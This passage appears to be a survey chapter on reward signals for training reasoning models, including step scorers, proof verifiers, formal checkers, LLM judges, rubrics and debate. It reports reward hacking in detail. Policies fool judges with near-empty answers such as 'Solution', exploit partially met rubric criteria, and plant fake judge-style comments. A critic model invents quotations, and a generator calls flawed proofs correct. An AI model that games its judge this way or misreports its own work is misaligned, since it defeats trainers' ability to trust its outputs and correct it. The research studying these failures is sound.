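*Math-Shepherd* found that a scorer trained on its automatic labels was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. It attributes this to its larger dataset and to its solutions being closer to those of the models it tested, since PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen team later found that testing a scorer by how well it chooses among solutions can hide its weaknesses.

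Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained step scorers on labels from continuations, from a judge and from people. They tested each scorer in two ways. In one, it picked the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted. In the other, a benchmark called ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score combines a, the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the first error, with b, the share of sound solutions it passes:

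F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that approves everything has an a of 0 and so scores 0.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best of eight: correct answers | ProcessBench: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge (a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues hand-checked solutions with correct answers and found that many contained wrong steps, especially on hard problems. A scorer that correctly rejects such a solution loses a point in the best-of-eight test, while one that overlooks the error gains a point. None of the three scorers beat a simple majority vote, which reached 66.2%.

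Researchers have concluded that training a step scorer on continuations teaches it to predict future success rather than check whether the current step is correct. Several published step scorers had also shifted toward predicting success. In more than 40% of solutions, these scorers gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge pointed to the same first error. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a scorer trained on it matched one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. With more data and the same filter, the team's 72-billion-parameter step scorer reached 78.3 on ProcessBench.

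This scorer did worse on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that leading models wrote to recent competition problems, most of which have no short final answer. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. The Qwen scorer fell to 37.3, while GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 69.7. The weaker scorers failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct.

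Using a step scorer as a reward adds the risk of reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit regularities in the scorer without reasoning better. DeepSeek had given this risk as one reason for dropping step scorers from R1.

### Training a judge for proofs

A proof can fail even if every written step is correct, for example because it leaves out a case. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to judge whole proofs, then used it to train a model that writes them.

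DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. One of its models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. Wrong proofs are scarce in such datasets. *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out that official solutions supply plenty of correct proofs, while reliably labelled wrong ones require expensive expert work.

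The judge, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, writes a list of the flaws it finds and then a score. If its score is s′ and the expert's is s, its reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by 1 or 0 depending on whether the output follows the required format. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, half that for 0.5, and nothing for 1.

This reward doesn't depend on which flaws the verifier lists. Suppose the real mistake in a proof is a division by a quantity that may be zero. The verifier could miss it, wrongly flag a valid inequality elsewhere, score the proof 0 and still receive the full reward, just as a model can be rewarded for a lucky guess.

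To stop this, DeepSeek asked experts to score the verifier's analyses. They judged whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. DeepSeek used these marks to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, and added its rating to the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis that objects only to a sound inequality should now get an R_meta of 0, which reduces its total reward to 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

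The meta-verifier also catches only invented flaws, not missed ones, because it is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises missed flaws.

### Rewarding a model for admitting flaws

DeepSeek then trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

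R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here R_Y equals s, the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the generator gives itself. R_meta rates the generator's written assessment. If the format is right and R_meta is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
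| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator's reward for a worthless proof is 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A better proof still scores much higher than an honest assessment of a bad one, so the generator does best by finding and fixing flaws before it answers.

The scheme depends on the verifier detecting flaws in the proof. If the verifier misses one and gives the proof a 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0.5 gets at most 0.88, while one that doesn't report it gets 1.00.

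### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. DeepSeek first gave human annotators a set of machine-written analyses to work from. It then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the flaw.
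3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. DeepSeek discards every other proof or sends it to experts.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't give the values of n, m and k. Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and three analyses score the proof 0, two score it 0.5 and three score it 1. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the zeros, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof stays unresolved, even if both of the 0.5 analyses are valid. The rule removes disputed proofs, which may be the most useful for training the verifier.

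In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but gives no agreement rate. Errors can still enter through the fourth step. If all n analyses miss a flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained on it as a correct proof.

### Who graded the results

DeepSeek's own verifier graded some of the results, and experts graded the others.

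| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house competition problems | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 8 analyses | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 32 analyses | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |
| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
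| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points |

The in-house comparison favours DeepSeek's model, because the model trained against earlier versions of the verifier that graded it. The experts' marks are better evidence. On the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90, they found 11 of the model's 12 proofs fully correct and minor errors in the other one.

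The Putnam score took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 checks of each. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts then graded the top-rated proof. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all its checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. On competition problems, then, the automatic score was a good predictor of what experts would accept.

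Other tests show a larger gap between models and people. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and asked 20 models to mark them out of 7. Two experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades, although the experts gave exactly the same mark to only 58% of the 48 solutions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged an average of 16 out of 21 research-level proofs. The models in that test often mistook a field's unstated conventions for errors.

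Human graders make mistakes too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that human graders had accepted. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine cases, nine others involved minor errors, and only two of its objections were nonsense. For a much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Disagreement with human labels is therefore not a reliable measure of a judge's mistakes once the judge is strong enough.

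### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

DeepSeek's method relies on checking the same proof many times. Suppose one check finds a certain flaw 30% of the time. If eight checks are independent, the probability that they all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A rule that rejects a proof if any check reports a flaw would catch this one about 94% of the time.

A majority vote would lose this advantage, because at least five of the eight checks would have to find the flaw, which happens only about 6% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. As they added checks, rejecting a proof after a single objection worked better, while majority voting hardly improved.

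The stricter rule is vulnerable to false alarms. If each check wrongly reports a flaw in a sound proof 5% of the time, eight independent checks reject 34% of sound proofs, and 64 reject 96%. DeepSeek's labelling procedure therefore confirms each reported flaw before acting on it.

Confirming an objection also seems to be easier than finding one, which would be a generation–verification gap within verification itself. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the same model either a whole solution or a solution with one suspected error pointed out. They scored how well its verdicts separated bad cases from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for suspected errors.

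All the figures for eight checks assume the checks are independent, but checks by one model aren't. Suppose that in each check the model has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws, and never finds those in the other half. A single check still catches 30% of flaws on average. Eight checks catch nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so they miss about 50% of flaws, instead of the 6% they would miss if they were independent.

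Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct before checking, and assume that correct proofs always pass. After k checks, the share of correct proofs among those that passed is

rₖ = p / ( p + (1 − p) mₖ )

where mₖ is the share of wrong proofs that pass all k checks. With independent checks, mₖ shrinks towards zero exponentially. But if a share b of the wrong proofs fools the model every time, mₖ never falls below b. With p at 0.5 and b at 0.1, no number of checks can raise the share of correct proofs above 91%.

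Correlation between verdicts slows progress even without a complete blind spot. Han gives an example in which half the proofs are correct, a single check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong proof have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Correct among those passed, if checks were independent | Correct among those passed, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
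| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five checks, assuming they are independent underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20. The wrong proofs that survive the early checks are the ones the model has most trouble detecting, so later checks catch fewer and fewer. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from measured proofs, but Nie and colleagues saw real checks level off in a similar way.

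Voting can even make a model worse at checking. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), majority voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores for checking altered solutions from 76.30% to 32.04%. If a model usually applies the wrong rule, voting discards the times it applies the right one. Han recommends using a checker that makes different mistakes, such as a model from another family or an external tool, instead of more checks by the same model.

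Better checking procedures help at the research level. Nie and colleagues had a model search each part of a solution for errors and then test each suspected error separately. With the system set to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions, it filtered out 58% of invalid solutions to research-level problems, or 62% after extra training, compared with 36% for voting. It also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts would still have to catch the more than one-third of invalid solutions that got through.

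### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker avoids these blind spots by applying fixed rules of logic. A proof in a language such as Lean or Isabelle must justify every step by a rule, and the program accepts it only if each rule applies. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that A implies that B implies A:

1. A (assumption)
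2. B (assumption)
3. A (from line 1)
4. B → A (from lines 2 and 3, dropping assumption B)

Dropping assumption A in the same way gives A → (B → A). The checker doesn't use the meanings of A and B, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result. If line 3 were "C (from line 1)", the checker would reject it every time.

A formal proof checker can supply the reward for proofs as an answer checker does for answers, giving 1 to a proof that passes and 0 to one that fails, and it needs no reference proof. Formal tools can also replace people in supplying labels for step scorers, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes.

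Error messages give a model more information than a score of 0. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asked models for machine-checkable proofs about programs. Across 1,000 attempts, 56.4% of first proofs were correct, and 79.7% were correct after the models revised them using the checker's feedback. The checks also exposed false claims that the models had judged to be true.

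This certainty requires writing the proof in full formal detail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO this way, but needed a great deal of computing. A year later, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six IMO problems with formal proofs, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues expect better informal reasoning to make formal proofs easier to find.

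Formal checking now extends far beyond competition problems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. No group of referees could have read that many lines in a day. A version of 76,000 lines followed within the week. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions.

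Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. A formal version must define that function correctly and exclude the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, to which the hypothesis doesn't apply. If a mistake in a definition made the statement trivially true, Lean would still accept a proof of it. The statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof, so mathematicians can read them closely.

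Even simple arithmetic can go wrong when a statement is translated into Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone translates "the shop's income minus its costs is never negative" using natural numbers, the result is true of every shop, even one that loses money, so a valid proof of it is no evidence for the original claim.

Experts can check the formal statement of one famous theorem, but training needs many thousands of problems. If a model translates them into Lean, its mistakes become part of the reward. When a mistranslation makes a problem trivial, proofs of it will pass every time, so training on it teaches nothing about the original problem. People or a judge model must compare each translation with the original, and a judge model brings back the blind spots that the formal checker was meant to remove.

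## Using a language model as the judge

Most requests to a model have no answer key and no formal statement to prove. A user may want a summary, advice about a cold or the opening of a story, and many different answers would do. For such tasks, developers can use a language model as the judge, because it can grade almost anything. But unlike the output of a program that compares two numbers, its grades depend on how an answer is written, and over many thousands of graded answers the policy can learn which ways of writing raise its score.

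### How a verdict becomes a reward

One method asks the judge for a mark out of ten. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, read off the probability that the judge gives to each possible mark and take the average:

s(y | x) = Σ i × P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

Here x is the request and y is the answer. If a judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the weighted average is 7.1. This average distinguishes between answers that would all have received a 7 if the judge had given a single whole-number score. Lee and colleagues rescale the average to run from −1 to 1 and use it as the reward.

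The judge can also compare two answers. Its choice may depend on which one it sees first, especially if the judge is a small model, so Lee and colleagues ask twice, swapping the order, and average the results. If the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the label is 60%. These labels can train a reward model just as human comparisons can.

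A rubric splits the decision into parts. It lists criteria for one particular request, each with a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, the reward is

R = ( Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g) ) / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ covers criteria with positive weights. Σ₋ covers those with negative weights, which describe faults.

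Suppose a user with a cold asks about antibiotics. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work on viruses, 3 for naming the symptoms that need a doctor and saying how soon to go, and −2 for suggesting leftover tablets. An answer explains the point about viruses, names the symptoms without saying how soon to go, and doesn't mention leftover tablets. Avoiding the −2 item counts as 2 points, so the answer earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly gives full credit for the half-met criterion, the score rises to 1.0. The rubric lets a developer see which criterion the judge got wrong, but the judge still decides whether each one is met.

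### Constitutional AI and the first comparison with human labels

Training on a model's judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It dates from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The team started with an assistant trained with human feedback only to be helpful, and replaced the harm labels with about ten principles in ordinary language, called the "constitution".

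In the first stage, the assistant answered a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompted it to criticise its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrite it. They repeated this several times with principles drawn at random, and fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and used the preference model to supply the reward.

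Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, probably in part because the instructions to workers had changed. Earlier workers had rewarded evasive answers, so the earlier assistants often refused to engage. The workers who compared the assistants were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and warned that the method automates decisions further and may make them harder to see.

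They had not compared AI and human labels directly. Lee and colleagues did so a year later, training one set of small models on labels from a larger Google model and another on human labels. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. Results for helpful dialogue were similar. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the baseline.

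AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two brought no improvement over human labels alone. Even when the judge was no larger than the policy, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Using the judge's scores directly as the reward worked at least as well as training a reward model first. It also avoided a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which become less and less like what the policy writes as training continues.

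People did the final grading in that study, which makes it better evidence than most later work. But the task was summarising Reddit posts, which the judge could easily do itself, and the training did not optimise for the judge's scores strongly enough to reveal the failures that later experiments found.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

For its V4 models, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which return only a number. On tasks that rules can't check, the policy judges its own answers instead. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy reasons about each answer before scoring it. Using the policy as the judge is a new way to deal with staleness, because the judge changes whenever the policy does.

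DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust and that the small set of human annotations was enough because the model generalises from them by reasoning. In describing the judge, DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations it used, how it scores the judge's verdicts, or what the error rate is.

Other evidence suggests caution on both points. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which simple patterns fooled judges that write out their verdicts in up to 77.9% of cases, while models that return only a score were robust to them. A small set of human labels can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 software repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. The researchers did not train the judge, so the drop may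 not apply to V4, but it shows why agreement has to be measured on cases not used to build the judge.

### How the reward can rise while answers get no better

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 correct and 8 wrong, so 87% of the accepted answers are correct. Now suppose the policy finds a writing style, perhaps one that ends with a confident summary, that gets the judge to accept 80% of wrong answers. The judge then accepts 54 correct and 32 wrong, so only 63% of the accepted answers are correct.

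The policy has solved no new problems, yet its average reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.86. Even if the new manner cut its accuracy to 50%, the average reward would still be 0.85. The gap between the average scores of correct and wrong attempts (J in the discussion of answer checkers) has fallen from 0.7 to 0.1, so the scores now give the policy little to learn from except the manner.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

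judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise behaves like the random checker errors described earlier. Bias depends on features that the policy can learn to produce, such as length or flattery of the user. Reward hacking here means raising the bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

A judge's bias doesn't affect GRPO training if it favours every attempt at a problem equally, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If the judge adds 0.2 to the scores of all eight attempts, their advantages don't change. A bias affects what the policy learns only if it changes some attempts' scores more than others.

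### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an extreme case in which one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:".

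The team then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word for "solution" in four languages. The problems came from five collections of mathematics and general questions, and every judge could see the reference answer.

| Judge | Average share of near-empty answers accepted | Worst combination of response and collection |
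|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The strongest judges accept few empty responses on average, but a policy in training can exploit a single one that works, and it gets more reward from that response whenever the judge accepts it more often than an honest attempt. On past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the word "Solution" as a full response 90.9% of the time, so a policy that can solve a tenth of those problems gets far more reward by writing the word. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 56.2% of them. o1 accepted an empty response most often on grade-school problems, where any decent policy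 gets more reward by answering.

Larger judges did not reliably make fewer false accepts. Among Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with relatively low false-accept rates, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question and giving the judge only the response and the reference answer worked much better for mathematics, cutting the 72-billion-parameter model's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Answers to general questions are often hard to judge without the question, and on one collection of such questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

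To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which typically describes what the solution will do, and labelled it as incorrect. They added these sentences to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were not in the training data, and agreed with human verdicts about as often as before. As the table shows, fine-tuning on the graded answers alone had already removed most of the problem, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the rest.

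The judges in the table are from 2025 or earlier. Gupta and Joshi were still citing these rates in October 2026, so it is unclear how often current models accept near-empty answers. Their survey describes another experiment in which five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs and within about 170 steps. It also describes a search, guided by the judge's output probabilities, which found tokens that fooled the judge more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper bound, since a policy would first have to find those tokens by chance.

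### How policies exploit rubrics

A long medical answer that almost meets its criteria is harder to screen out than a colon. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training.

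Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just started getting credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
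| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges gave credit wrongly several times more often among the policy's new gains than in the test before training, as one would expect if training steers the policy toward the judge's mistakes. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

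Cases of wrongly given credit fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, as in the antibiotics example, where the timing was missing. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that the mistakes come more from the task of checking rubrics than from either model.

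Using a stronger judge did not fix flaws in the rubrics. The panel preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model when it used the rubrics, but strong judges preferred the untrained model when they compared the answers without a rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material tended to raise the score. The comparison without a rubric had no human judges, but model judges usually favor long and thorough answers, which makes their preference for the untrained model more convincing.

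Developers can try to repair a rubric before training or keep the policy from adapting to it. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial answers to find defects, then repairs them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops a random selection of criteria at every step, so the list that the policy optimises keeps changing. It measures hacking by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers as the training judge. A constant bias in either judge can't make one judge's scores rise during training while the other's fall, because it shifts that judge's scores by the same amount throughout.

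### Style, and a judge's own writing

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges for an overall preference between answers and for separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models they compared, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, because each judge gave both the style and overall scores, and a good overall impression may have raised its style score.

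In a second experiment, the researchers altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected a single fact. Still, a policy trained against such a judge would raise its score much more by fixing its tone than by checking its facts. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may weigh errors more heavily.

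It is harder to establish whether judges favour their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are better, so naive comparisons can mistake quality for bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Hiding which model had written each answer made little difference, so the judges were probably responding to features of the text.

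Weaker evidence suggests that judges also favour answers from related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured answers from their own model family, but that calculation includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found a preference within the family in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models.

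Two other studies found little or no such favoritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark graded by three leading models, found no strong tendency for judges to grade models from their own family more leniently. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined earlier experiments in which models chose between texts, and found that the judges generally preferred model-written text but had no detectable additional preference for their own.

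For training, a preference that many judges share may matter more than a judge's favouritism towards a particular model. All the attempts in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a bonus for that model's writing would cancel out, but a preference for attempts that sound more like a typical model answer would still change their relative scores. If most judges share that preference, switching to a judge from another company won't remove it.

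### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can stop a policy from misleading its judge. They trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen, as the judge. They chose competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but used the answers only for measurement. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers intended this because developers may in future have to supervise strong models with weaker ones.

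In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge read it eight times, giving a verdict each time. The reward was the fraction of verdicts that accepted the final answer, so six acceptances gave 0.75. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The critic received one minus the solver's reward, so it received 0.25 when the solver received 0.75. The solver and critic did not see each other's private reasoning, and the judge did not see either's.

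Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments disguised as the judge's own evaluation. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also learned to use an authoritative tone and to claim that problems were flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

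With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap between training with the judge alone (72.6% accuracy) and training with the answer checker (77.3%). The gap was 4.7 points, so debate raised accuracy by only 2.1 points.

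Staying near the peak matters more in practice than the table shows, because the table gives each method's result at its best point in training. The researchers could identify that point because they had the answers. A developer who needs a judge doesn't have the answers, so they would see the reward rising and keep training past the peak.

The critic could also hack the judge, so its critiques needed a length limit. In early trials without one, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. If the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions earn about the same and the solver has nothing to learn from. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. The limits worked, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think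 debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restricts them.

The restricted critic still argued dishonestly. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it was rewarded for rejections. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage and brought accuracy close to that of the ordinary debate.

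Other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one. A frozen critic did no better than having no critic, so the critic apparently has to learn along with the solver. Kenton and colleagues also mention concurrent work by another group, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. Debate training is slower and more expensive. Its main untested assumption is that it will work where no answer key exists. That may not hold, because a false claim in mathematics is easier to expose than a misleading one in an essay.

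### The most accurate judge may not train the best policy

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers with known verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether the judge that scores best on such a test also trains the best policy for creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right 79% of the time, and they used its choices as the reference. They then trained smaller judges to match those choices. Some judges answered immediately, and others reasoned first.

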